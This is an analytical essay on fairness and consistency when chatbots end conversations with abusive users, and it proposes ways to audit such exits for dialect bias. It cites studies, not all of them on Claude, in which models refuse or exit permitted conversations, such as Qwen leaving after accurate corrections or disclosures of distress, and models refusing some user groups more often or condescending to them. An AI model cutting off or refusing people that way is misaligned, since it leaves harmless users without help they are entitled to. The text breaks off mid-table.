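Consistency, accuracy and fairness can each fail while the other two hold. Suppose informed reviewers split evenly over whether a conversation is cruel, and a model ends the conversation in half of its runs, whichever group the user belongs to. Neither decision is clearly wrong and no group does worse, but each user's outcome depends on chance. A model that always ends the conversation at the word "useless" is consistent, and it treats groups alike if they all use the word equally often, but it is wrong about most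 of the people it cuts off. A model that always gives the same answer for the same conversation and is right about 99.9% of conversations is still unfair if nearly all its mistakes affect speakers of one dialect.

One way to measure a model's consistency is how often two runs on the same input disagree. If the model exits with probability p, the chance that only the first run exits is p(1−p), and the chance that only the second exits is the same, so the two runs disagree with probability 2p(1−p). That is about 2% when p is 0.01, 18% when p is 0.1, and a maximum of 50% when p is 0.5.

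Rare exits therefore look consistent even if they are random. They are also more likely in long conversations. If a model has a 1% chance of exiting at each of 20 replies, and the chances are independent, it will end about 18% of such conversations.

An average exit rate doesn't show how consistent a model is. A rate of 10% could mean that the model always leaves the same tenth of conversations, so two runs never disagree, or that it has a 10% chance of leaving each conversation.

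### Three ways to offer an exit

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, studied when language models choose to leave. Fish works at Anthropic, and Ensign took part in the company's fellowship programme. They offered models an exit in three ways:

| Method | How the model leaves | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | It calls a tool described in its instructions | Some models lose track of the tool in long conversations |
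| Phrase | It writes a set phrase | The same, and the phrase can appear in the user's chat |
| Question | After each reply, a temporary message asks whether it wants to continue | The order of the options affects the answer, and some exits are false |

In all three methods, the model could leave simply because it preferred a new conversation, and it was told that its choice would not affect the current one. Anthropic restricts Claude's exits to abuse and to a last resort, but the study had neither restriction. It therefore measures how readily models leave, not how often they judge a user abusive.

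Ensign and colleagues estimated how often models would exit conversations in ordinary use. They took real English conversations from WildChat, which gave users free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in return for their data, and transcripts from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their ChatGPT conversations. Three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2b and GLM-4-32B) wrote their own reply to every user message, given the conversation up to that point. A conversation counted as an exit if the model left at any point. The raw rates ranged from 0.28% to 32%, depending on the model and the method.

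These rates are probably too high, for two reasons. The first is that the question method produces false exits, in which the model chooses to leave after misunderstanding the question. On WildChat, 1,852 of Qwen's 8,319 exits (22%) were false. For example, if a user had been asking for translations, Qwen might treat the exit question as another text to translate. If a user had forgotten to attach a document, Qwen might take the question for the missing document. Asking Qwen to confirm its choice caught only 166 of the false exits, even when it reasoned first. Since these exits came from misunderstanding the question, the 22% doesn't measure how often Qwen misjudged users.

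The second reason is that GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 had written the earlier replies in these conversations. In a separate test, models were more likely to leave after another model's reply than after their own, which suggests the raw rates could be up to four times too high. Ensign and colleagues could not fully explain this. GPT-4's standard refusal, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", may have contributed, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's more varied replies had a similar effect.

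With both corrections, the estimated rates range from 0.06% to 7%. The true rates could be higher, because the corrections assume the largest likely overestimate, a factor of four. The highest estimate is still more than a hundred times the lowest, and most of that difference comes from the choice of model and method rather than users' behavior.

### Which conversations the models left

In tests on BailBench, switching to a different method also changed which messages led models to leave. Ensign and colleagues built this set of 1,630 invented user messages to compare more models, basing it on situations in which Qwen had left real chats and on an existing list of harmful requests. They ran each message ten times per method. Rewording a method mostly raised or lowered the exit rate without much changing the kinds of message that led to exits. Moving the exit question into the model's standing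 instructions produced a fourth pattern of exits, and the researchers left the cause as an open question.

Even the order of the options could strongly affect whether a model left. One small model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, left 59% of the time on 59 neutral prompts when the option to leave came first, and 11% when the option to continue came first. This model was an extreme case, leaving almost every kind of conversation. But Claude 3.5 Haiku also favoured one position on some BailBench messages and the opposite position on others, so a developer can't correct for order by subtracting a constant.

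The published BailBench rates combine all the messages, so they don't show how often two runs of the same message disagree.

Some exits from the real chats were clearly undesirable. Qwen left some chats after users had accurately corrected it, and its stated reason was that it might otherwise keep giving wrong information. Messages in capital letters also led to exits, as did discussions of mental health concerns, bodily functions and writer's block. In the emotional cases, Qwen's stated reason was that it found such topics difficult to handle. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but the pattern is worrying whatever its cause, because it would cut off people in distress and people whose pushback Anthropic's rule allows.

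A model could also leave a conversation without first warning the user by refusing a request. Ensign and colleagues estimated that this happened in up to 13% of the real conversations, before correcting for overestimation. Jailbreaks tended to make models refuse less often but leave more often. A model that rarely refuses harmless requests may therefore still leave too readily.

The study's WildChat conversations were all in English, and the three models that continued them were small by current standards. BailBench covers many more models, including Claude and OpenAI models, but each test is a single message, and 1,460 of the 1,630 messages are harmful requests. It contains no abusive users and no one who persists after a refusal. The median exit rates on BailBench, 2.2% for Anthropic's models and 1.7% for OpenAI's, are therefore weak evidence of how either company's models respond to cruelty.

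### Claude models and abusive users

*AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse* (Mehta, 2026) describes a small experiment that did include abusive users. Mehta gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an exit tool with instructions that closely followed Anthropic's public description, including the last-resort condition. The user's messages came from 24 scripts of five to eight messages each, which continued regardless of the model's replies. Each script ran four times with the tool available.

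| User's behaviour | Conversations the model ended |
|---|---|
| Asks to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| Persists with harmful requests | 8 of 16 |
| Repeats pointless messages | 2 of 8 |
| Is rude but focused on a task | 2 of 12 |
| Escalates insults | 0 of 16 |
| Insists that the model exists to serve | 0 of 12 |
| Begs the model not to leave, out of dependency | 0 of 12 |
| Expresses serious distress | 0 of 8 |

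The model left two of 12 conversations with users who were merely frustrated and none of 16 with users who were verbally abusive. Those two exits would break Anthropic's rule. Staying with the abusive users may have been correct, because a few insults without slurs may fall short of extreme cruelty. These samples are too small to give a reliable error rate. The results are compatible with a true exit rate of about 2% to 48% for frustrated users and up to 21% for abusive ones. These ranges assume the conversations were independent, but each category had only two to four scripts.

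When the tool was available, the model's replies to verbal abuse were about half a point more appeasing on a five-point scale. This result is tentative because another instance of the same model scored the replies.

Anthropic's own evidence comes from its system cards, which report its testing of new models. For the April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another Claude model interview Mythos Preview roughly 50 times on each of 17 aspects of its situation. Mythos Preview's answers were consistently negative about dealing with abusive users, and favored being able to leave those who were needlessly abusive. But the answers also consistently expressed a preference for trying to help an abusive user, rather than leaving, in most cases.

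Anthropic had models choose between a change to their own situation and a minor benefit to a user, such as saving a few hours. The ability to end interactions was among the changes they valued least. On average, the five models tested preferred it to the minor benefit 23% of the time.

These choices were fairly stable under rewording. Anthropic asked each question 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and Mythos Preview departed from its own majority answer 8% of the time. By the formula above, two randomly chosen versions of a question would disagree at most about 15% of the time. Older models were less consistent, departing from their majority answers up to 24% of the time. Context mattered more than wording. Mythos Preview chose changes to its own situation over minor help 83% of the time when the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, but only 59% of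 the time when the prompt didn't mention the team.

The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, described the model as unusually sceptical of its own self-reports (Anthropic, 2026). Its responses repeatedly included requests that Anthropic check those reports against evidence of its internal states. According to *Fable and Mythos*, thezvi's commentary on the card, the model's stated preferences again included being able to end interactions with abusive users, which the commentary adds it can already do. Stated preferences are weak evidence of when a model will end a conversation, particularly if the model advises against relying on them.

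For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also identified types of conversation on Claude.ai in which existing models had expressed negative emotion, including some with strongly abusive users. It then had Claude Opus 4.6 play the user in 30 simulated conversations of each type. Mythos Preview generally showed no strong negative emotion, but Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 became increasingly distressed when a user kept criticising them. Those were the first two models that Anthropic allowed to end chats, so the chats they ended may be a poor guide to how newer models behave. Anthropic reported the emotions that models expressed in these simulations, but not whether they would have ended the chats.

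Claude Code had no exit tool when Anthropic published this card, and Mythos Preview ranked that among its main concerns. Claude Code gained one only recently, and the simulated chats may not predict how a model treats a programmer who swears at it for hours.

### Different models, different verdicts

No study has compared how several companies' models judge the same abusive user, but many have compared how they judge hate speech. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes in its review of this research that language models often disagree markedly about the same content.

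*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) is probably the largest of these comparisons. Fasching and Lelkes generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups of people with stock hateful, positive and neutral phrases, and had seven systems score each sentence for hate from 0 to 1. Four were general language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The other three were OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services and the Perspective API.

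Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. These gaps can overstate how much the systems disagree, because each has its own threshold for flagging hate speech. For example, hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.42 on OpenAI's moderation service and 0.94 on Mistral's. But OpenAI's appears to flag anything above 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.63, so both averages were above the threshold.

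The disagreement was harder to dismiss when a positive sentence contained a slur, as in "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences 0.86 to 1.00, and OpenAI's service scored them 0.02 to 0.14. Claude scored them high because of the slur, while OpenAI's service apparently gave more weight to the positive sentiment. A chatbot has to make a similar choice when a user insults it in a friendly way, so one company's model might end a conversation that another's would continue. Most systems rarely raised false alarms on positive sentences without slurs.

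Agreement also varied with the group a sentence attacked. Scores were most consistent for hate based on sexual orientation, gender or race, and least consistent for hate based on education or special interests. Fasching and Lelkes used artificial English sentences and models from 2024, so these gaps may differ in size for current models.

A model's verdict can also change with its persona, the character a developer tells it to adopt. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), four language models labelled hate speech while playing 16 personality types. Both the persona and the choice of model significantly affected the labels. Companies often give their chatbots a persona, so two products built on the same model could judge the same user differently.

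### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Two versions of a system trained on the same data in the same way can still classify the same text differently. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the classifier's partly random starting state and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a leading public classifier and ran them on four collections of difficult texts.

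On average, two versions disagreed on 8.3% of the texts. But for 34% of the texts, at least one of the 35 versions disagreed with the others. Gomez and colleagues call such verdicts arbitrary because only the seed explains why a text passes or fails. The versions typically split about 14% to 86% on these texts. In a second experiment with another classifier, two versions disagreed on 6.9% of texts, and 24% of texts received conflicting verdicts.

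The 34% figure overstates the risk for any one user, because it grows with the number of versions. The 8.3% figure is more relevant to a company that replaces one version with another, but it is probably also too high for ordinary messages. These texts were hard to classify (the public classifier was only 58% to 83% accurate on them), and classifiers that make more mistakes can disagree more often. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 2% of texts can disagree on at most 4%. Difficulty does not explain all of the disagreement, because the versions sometimes disagreed even about texts on which all the human annotators agreed.

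A new version of a model could therefore have the same error rate as the old one but end conversations with different users. It might misread a user who had learned to write to the old version without trouble. A company that compared only the overall error rates would not notice the change.

Gomez and colleagues also found that arbitrary verdicts were more common for texts attacking some groups. In the first experiment, about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people received conflicting verdicts, compared with about 30% of those attacking women or men. In the second, racist texts received conflicting verdicts more than twice as often as texts attacking women or men. Gomez and colleagues consider this discriminatory because some groups' protection from abuse depends more on chance.

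These groups are the targets of the texts, not their writers, so the finding doesn't show whose conversations a chatbot would end arbitrarily. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question more directly because it varied the speaker's linguistic identity. The share of hate speech labels that flipped differed between ethnicities, though larger models were more robust.

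## Would wrongful exits fall unevenly?

No published figures compare exits between groups of users, so the case that wrongful exits fall unevenly has to rest on related evidence. It is an argument with four premises:

1. A model judges whether a user is abusive mainly from the user's language.
2. Automated systems misread that language more often for some groups than for others.
3. Current chatbots still misread it.
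4. The last-resort conditions on exits don't filter out the misreadings.

If all four hold, wrongful exits affect some groups more than others. The evidence gets thinner further down the list.

### Language as evidence of abuse

Current chatbots may use context to judge what a user is doing, rather than just react to vocabulary. But that context is also language, so it helps only if the model interprets it correctly.

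Wording seems to affect when chatbots withdraw. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes 448 five-turn conversations with eight models, run in July 2026. The user asked for help with a harmless task, such as coding or planning. In most conversations the user moved from frustration to insults to sustained abuse, but in a smaller set the user stayed frustrated and never insulted the model. On the tasks both sets shared, the models announced an unconditional end in 11 of 96 escalating conversations and in 1 of 64 frustrated ones. The two sets differed in other ways too, so insults may not explain the whole gap.

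The best evidence that systems misread some groups more often comes from research on African American English and reclaimed slurs. Much of that effect comes from swear words, but this doesn't justify the misreadings, because swearing isn't reliable evidence of hostility. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched about 1.5 million English messages to chatbots from 2023 for signs of mistreatment, including profanity. A language model then checked 78 of the messages flagged for profanity and judged only nine to be the user's own abuse of the chatbot. A chatbot that treated such flags as proof of abuse would usually be wrong, and on Searchable's figures its mistakes would affect more men than women.

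### Whether current chatbots still misread users

Most of the dialect research tested old classifiers, and newer models that understand language much better might not have the problem. The best evidence for this is the experiment by Haq and Saldías, in which dialect made little difference. But the request they used contained no swearing, and the worst misreadings involve words that sound hostile.

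*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post as a reclaimed or derogatory use. The systems' agreement with the majority of annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. For the N-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached only 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have beaten all but two of the systems, and those two did better only when their instructions included extra definitions.

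These results probably overstate the problem for today's chatbots. GPT-4o, one of the stronger models in the test, dates from 2024. The annotators also assumed that each author belonged to the group, but the models' basic instructions did not say this explicitly. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved some models but made two others worse. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved because it gave both kinds of post lower scores, not because it got better at telling them apart.

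Training can also pass a bias on to newer models. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that 17 popular reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, matched human preferences less well for African American English than for mainstream white English. It is unclear how much of this bias reaches a finished chatbot.

### Unequal refusals

The closest direct evidence comes from studies of unequal refusals, because a refusal, like an exit, withholds help from the user. These studies examine what *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) calls first-person fairness, or fairness toward the user rather than toward someone the user asks about.

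*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with and without a short biography describing the user's education, English proficiency or country of origin. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the user was a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.61% without a biography. The paper found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and less than 1% of its refusals to highly educated users. In one refusal, Claude described the question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

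In a 2026 version of the paper, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared biographies that differed only in education. Claude answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for a highly educated Iranian user and 69.3% for a less educated one. For American users, the figures were 94.1% and 91.7%. Refusals counted against these scores, so they may account for some of the gaps.

The other two models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, refused less educated, non-native speakers no more often than users without a biography. GPT-4 had written many of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some were caricatures. Claude 3 Opus is also several generations old. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, provide newer support for the finding on English proficiency, though they measured the quality of answers rather than refusals. They rewrote real users' prompts at different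 levels of fluency, and 34 open models gave noticeably worse answers to the least fluent versions.

GPT-3.5's refusals also varied with the user's identity. For *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent it more than 225,000 requests, most of them after an introduction that revealed something about the user. The model refused requests for forbidden information more often when the user was young, female or Asian American. It also refused political requests more often when they conflicted with the user's politics. It refused conservative requests 76% of the time when the user was liberal and 44% when the user was conservative, and liberal requests 40% of the time when the user was liberal and 68% when the user was conservative.

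The demographic gaps are less certain than the political ones. Each group had only five biographies, all written by ChatGPT. Refusal rates for forbidden information differed significantly even between two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group.

Among recent models, Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, examined what happens when a user discloses a mental health condition. The models carried out multi-step tasks with software tools. One version of the prompt began with a biography that mentioned an ordinary job and hobbies, and another added the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Average scores on harmless tasks fell:

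| Model | No biography | Ordinary biography | Condition disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% |

The ordinary biography accounted for more than half of each fall. Refusals of harmless tasks also rose, but the disclosure's additional effect was modest and not always statistically reliable.

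Other recent studies found gaps in refusal rates that were small or ran in unexpected directions. In Haq and Saldías's experiment, Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse a Singaporean. Nearly all of Gemma's refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and seemed to reflect confusion more than disapproval. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% in standard English. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili.

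In several of these studies, only one model showed a clear gap, while the others rarely refused anyone or treated the groups alike. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) similarly reports that some models never refused prompts with a Black persona, while others refused them 40% of the time. Unequal refusals therefore seem to depend on how a company built a particular model. The fault found in Claude 3 Opus and the good result for GPT-4 don't establish how their successors behave.

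Refusals are also an imperfect guide to exits for cruelty, because a model usually refuses over what the user asked for rather than how the user behaved. These experiments mostly recorded a single answer or task, so they provide little evidence about a decision that should follow several failed attempts at redirection.

### The last-resort conditions

If every misreading were an independent accident, requiring several failed redirections would remove nearly all wrongful exits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to judge a user abusive three times before it may exit. For harmless users, each judgment is wrong 1% of the time in group A and 2% of the time in group B. The number of wrongful exits per million harmless conversations depends on how the errors are related:

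| Errors in the three judgments | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Fully correlated | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 |

If the errors are independent, their probabilities multiply, giving 0.01³ and 0.02³. If they are fully correlated, a model that misreads a user once will misread them every time, so the extra judgments remove no errors.

Although the ratio of 8 is higher, it amounts to seven extra wrongful exits per million conversations, compared with 10,000 extra under full correlation. A ratio between groups is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) point out in *Fairness Under Composition* that algorithms that are fair in isolation can form an unfair system when combined, so testing a single abuse judgment is not enough to show that the whole system is fair.

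Real errors are probably closer to correlated than independent, because the same model reads the same person's style each time. But redirection gives the user a chance to explain or rephrase. Suppose that after a first mistake, each later judgment is wrong 30% of the time for group A and 50% for group B, whose explanations the model also interprets less accurately. Wrongful exits then fall to 900 per million for group A and 5,000 per million for group B. The last-resort condition helps both groups, but it helps group A more, and the ratio of group B's wrongful exits to group A's rises from 2 to about 5.6.

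Some evidence suggests that chatbots do wait before ending a conversation. None of the models that Guey and colleagues tested announced an unconditional end in the first three turns of an escalating conversation. They did so in 4 of 384 replies at the fourth turn and 62 of 384 at the fifth. Ensign and colleagues quote an instruction that set a much lower threshold for Bing Chat, telling it to end the conversation whenever there was confrontation, stress or tension with the user. Under that instruction, a single misreading could be enough to end the conversation.

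Guey and colleagues also found little difference between languages. At the fifth turn, the models announced an end to 30 of 192 English conversations and 32 of 192 Chinese ones. This is mild evidence against a language gap, but it doesn't measure wrongful exits, because the simulated users really were abusive. English and Chinese also both have plenty of training text, so the result may not hold for languages with less.

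The choice of model mattered far more. Gemini 3.1 Pro announced an end in 24 of 48 conversations, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 never did. The study recorded what the models wrote, not whether a conversation closed. Claude Fable 5 always offered further help, but it stepped back from the task in 42 of its 48 final replies, and only seven contained any work on the task. A model that mistakes a user for an abuser may therefore stop helping long before it exits, and counting exits would not show this.

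No experiment has followed harmless users from different groups through several failed redirections, so the claim that misreadings persist despite the last-resort conditions is the weakest part of the argument. Wrongful exits still seem more likely to fall unevenly. They would fall evenly only if those conditions cancelled out any remaining gap in how the model judges different groups, and the conditions don't target that gap.

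### When abuse is rare

A small difference in false positive rates can matter a lot if abuse is rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of two groups has a million conversations with a model and that 1 in 10,000 is abusive. The model detects 90% of the abusive conversations and ends every conversation it judges abusive.

| False positive rate | Correct exits | Wrongful exits | Share of exits that are correct |
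|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | About 8% |
| 0.2% | 90 | About 2,000 | About 4% |

One group has about 1,000 more wrongful exits than the other, although the model correctly leaves open nearly the same share of harmless conversations in each (99.9% and 99.8%).

The base rate of abuse for Claude is unknown. Zeng and colleagues estimated that users mistreated the chatbot in 0.90% of the messages in their 2023 collection, but many of these were attempts to bypass its restrictions or pressure it into sexual content. The collection came from a site where people tested and compared models, and Zeng and colleagues warn against treating the figure as typical of ordinary use. Anthropic's rule covers only extreme cruelty, and the base rate for that is probably much lower.

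### Two measures of fairness

Fairness can mean equal false positive rates, so that a harmless user runs the same risk of a wrongful exit in every group. It can also mean equal precision, where precision is the share of exits that are correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equal precision "predictive parity" and shows why it generally conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ.

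Let *b* be a group's base rate, *D* the share of abusive conversations that the model detects, and *P* its precision. Correct exits make up *bD* of all the group's conversations. For every correct exit there are (1 − *P*)/*P* wrongful ones. Dividing the wrongful exits by the share of conversations that are harmless, 1 − *b*, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *P*)/*P* × *D*

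If two groups have the same *P* and *D* but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 conversations is abusive in group A and 2 in 10,000 in group B, and that the model detects 90% of the abuse in both:

| What the model equalises | False positive rate, A and B | Precision, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.1% and 0.1% | 8% and 15% |
| Precision | 0.1% and 0.2% | 8% and 8% |

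Equal precision doubles the risk of a wrongful exit for harmless users in group B, only because other people in their group are abusive more often. The model could equalise both precision and the risk to harmless users by detecting only 45% of the abuse in group B, but it would then treat abusive users in the two groups unequally. The conflict disappears if abuse is equally common in both groups or the model makes no mistakes. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) adds that many models can nearly satisfy several fairness measures at once if small differences are acceptable.

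Rates of abuse may well differ between groups of users. In the conversations Zeng and colleagues studied, the share in which users harassed the model ranged from 0.54% to 7.21% across 24 models. Most of this variation appeared in users' first messages, before the model had replied, so it mainly reflected differences in who used each model.

This conflict became well known through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be rearrested. Among defendants who were not rearrested, it rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both statements were true, which was possible because the two groups had different rearrest rates in the data, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

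Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. Equalising them would require different thresholds for people who are equally likely to be rearrested or, in this case, to be abusive. Long instead asks for calibration, meaning that the same score reflects the same likelihood in every group.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't excuse the misreadings described here. If a model gives harmless banter in one dialect the same score as cruelty in another, its scores are not calibrated, and the model is unfair by Long's standard too. A provider could miss this if its reviewers also misread the dialect. They would label the banter as abuse, which would inflate the group's apparent rate of abuse and make the wrongful exits look correct.

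The false positive rate is the more useful measure for wrongful exits because it gives a harmless user's risk of being wrongly cut off. Precision is more useful to a company deciding how far to trust an exit as evidence of abuse. If precision is 8%, an exit is very weak grounds for penalizing the user further.

### How serious a wrongful exit is

In Claude's chat service, a wrongful exit usually does little direct harm, because the user can start a new chat or branch off from an earlier message. It does more harm to someone who doesn't notice that they can branch off, or who loses hours of work in Claude Code.

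An exit also implies that the user was cruel, because the chat displays a notice that Claude ended it and exits now enforce a rule against cruelty. That accusation is worse for people whom others already tend to misjudge. Dorn and colleagues describe a stereotype of Black people as angry, which they link to health risks and to heavier policing in schools with many Black students. If Claude ends a conversation over a Black user's joke, the user may recognise the same stereotype.

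An account suspension would do much more damage than a single exit. If repeated exits can lead to suspension, which Anthropic has not confirmed, a small gap between groups' error rates could produce a larger gap in suspensions. Suppose every user has 1,000 harmless conversations a year and is suspended after three exits. If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.1% would lead to suspension for about 8% of harmless users within a year, while doubling the rate to 0.2% would raise that share to about 32%, roughly four times as many.

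The gravest mistake would be to leave someone in crisis. Anthropic's exception for users at imminent risk works only if Claude recognises the risk, and that judgment also depends on language. In the study by Dorn and colleagues, annotators who spoke African American English generally noticed more emotion in tweets than the other annotators, except for disgust, which the others saw too often in tweets rich in the dialect. A model that reads the dialect as an outsider does could miss fear or sadness and see only hostility.

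In the small test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model stayed in all eight conversations with users in serious distress, but the test did not vary dialect. Wrongful exits during a crisis may be very rare. When one happens, being able to start a new chat may not help much if the person takes the exit as another rejection.

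## How to audit exits for bias

An audit could replace much of this inference with measurement. Auditors can use test conversations to change one thing at a time, such as the user's dialect. To find out how often a model cuts off real users, they need live records, which only the provider holds. A full audit needs both kinds of evidence, but it can start with the tests, which are cheaper.

### Matched-pair tests

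A matched-pair test can vary the language or the user's stated identity as well as the dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes how to test a live chatbot for dialect bias. The auditor collects realistic prompts, rewrites them in other dialects, sends every version to the chatbot and compares the replies. The researchers entered 720 prompts in the phone app for Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and it gave worse answers to prompts in minority dialects. An audit of exits could follow the same steps, but it would need whole conversations, because an exit should come only after several messages.

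Rewriting a conversation in another dialect can easily change the amount of swearing too. Harvey and colleagues examined tweets in African American English (AAE) that earlier studies had paired with standard English versions written by online workers. The workers' instructions were to keep most swear words, but when Harvey and colleagues searched for common ones, the AAE tweet contained more of them than its partner in over 10% of pairs. An exit test that used these pairs would confuse the effect of dialect with that of swearing. To separate the two, an auditor can prepare four versions of each conversation, with and without swearing in each dialect.

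Translations into another language need similar care. Bilingual speakers should match the strength of an insult and not its wording.

Ideally, speakers of each dialect write the versions in it. If that costs too much, Harvey and colleagues suggest Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard English using rules based on linguists' records of 51 English dialects. They advise against using language models, which exaggerate dialect features. But *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that artificial AAE understates the effects of the real dialect. A program that mostly changes grammar would also miss many of the words that classifiers misread. Whoever writes the versions, speakers of the dialect should check that they sound natural, mean the same thing and are equally hostile.

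*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* adds another check. The researchers took real AAE tweets, had a language model translate them into standard English and then back into AAE, and asked other models to label the sentiment of each version. If a model gives the original and the back-translation the same label, the translation probably kept the meaning. A different label for the standard English version then points to dialect. Their measure of consistency is

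P(y_AAE = y_standard | y_AAE = y_back)

where each *y* is the model's label for that version. They counted only back-translations that AAE speakers found natural. In an audit of exits, *y* would be the decision to end or continue the conversation. The check has a drawback, because it discards conversations on which the model is unstable, and some wrongful exits may happen in exactly those.

Harvey and colleagues sent each prompt once because Rufus kept giving the same answer. Auditing exits takes many more runs. If a model has a 1% chance of ending a conversation, the chance of seeing an exit in ten runs is less than 10%. Auditors should use borderline but harmless conversations, in which exits are common enough to compare. The resulting rates will be much higher than those in everyday use.

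Repeated runs of the same conversation are not independent evidence, so the auditor should treat each conversation as one data point. Suppose an auditor runs 400 conversations 20 times in each of two dialects, one of them African American English (AAE). In 376 conversations, the model ends both versions equally often, and usually it never ends either. It ends the AAE version more often in 18 conversations and less often in 6. If dialect had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

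Outsiders often can't automate tests on the real product, but they can build a copy from the same model and instructions, much as Mehta did by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 an imitation exit tool. Harvey and colleagues warn that a copy may be meaningless if the auditor doesn't know the underlying model or its instructions. They also recommend comparing the copy with the real chatbot on a small set of prompts.

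### Simulated conversations that escalate

Short tests miss wrongful exits that develop over an hour of conversation. To find them, an auditor can write conversations that become more hostile in stages: a plain request, frustration, swearing at the task, swearing at the model, and finally degradation with no task left. The auditor records when the model first redirects the user, when it first warns them, and when it ends the conversation. If the model warns speakers of African American English while they are still swearing at the task, but warns others only once they insult the model, that is a disparity even if the model never ends a conversation.

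In some of these conversations, the user should become frustrated but not abusive, to measure how often the model leaves wrongly. In others, the user should become outright cruel, because otherwise a model that never left a conversation would get a perfect score.

With a fixed script, every simulated user behaves identically but can't respond when the model tries to redirect the conversation. A language model playing the user can respond, but may be a poor substitute for a person. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online shopping tasks. The success rates of the AI systems helping them varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least reliable for speakers of African American English and Indian English, two groups that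 an audit of exits would particularly need to cover. A compromise is to have real speakers write several responses to each redirection, such as an explanation or an annoyed repetition, and have software pick the one that fits.

The model under test should also write its own side of the conversation, because Ensign and colleagues found that another model's replies can make it more likely to leave. But the two versions of a conversation will soon diverge, and one harsh reply can make the user harsher. An auditor can first run each conversation freely to see how earlier replies led to the last decision, then repeat the test with everything fixed up to the final message to isolate that decision.

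### Reviewing real exits

Invented conversations can only test for misreadings that someone thought of, so people also need to read real ones. The provider would draw a random sample of exits, remove those that users requested or that followed harmful requests, and give the rest to reviewers who know the published rule. Most reviewers of a conversation in AAE should speak it, and conversations from other affected groups should likewise go mostly to reviewers from those groups. A few reviewers should judge conversations from several groups, so that a difference in strictness between panels isn't mistaken for a difference between users.

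Reviewers shouldn't know what the model decided, so the provider should remove any notice that Claude ended the chat and mix in conversations that continued, cut to a similar length.

Conversations that continued are also the only place to find false negatives. An auditor who reviews only exits might learn that the model wrongly cut off more people in one group, but not that it missed more abuse from another, as Meta did with posts in Hebrew.

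Random sampling is inefficient when abuse is rare. If 1 in 10,000 of the continued conversations is abusive, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 to find one. The provider can instead sample heavily from conversations that contained a warning and lightly from the rest. Here is an invented example with a million continued conversations:

| Continued conversations | Total | Reviewed | Found abusive | Estimated abusive |
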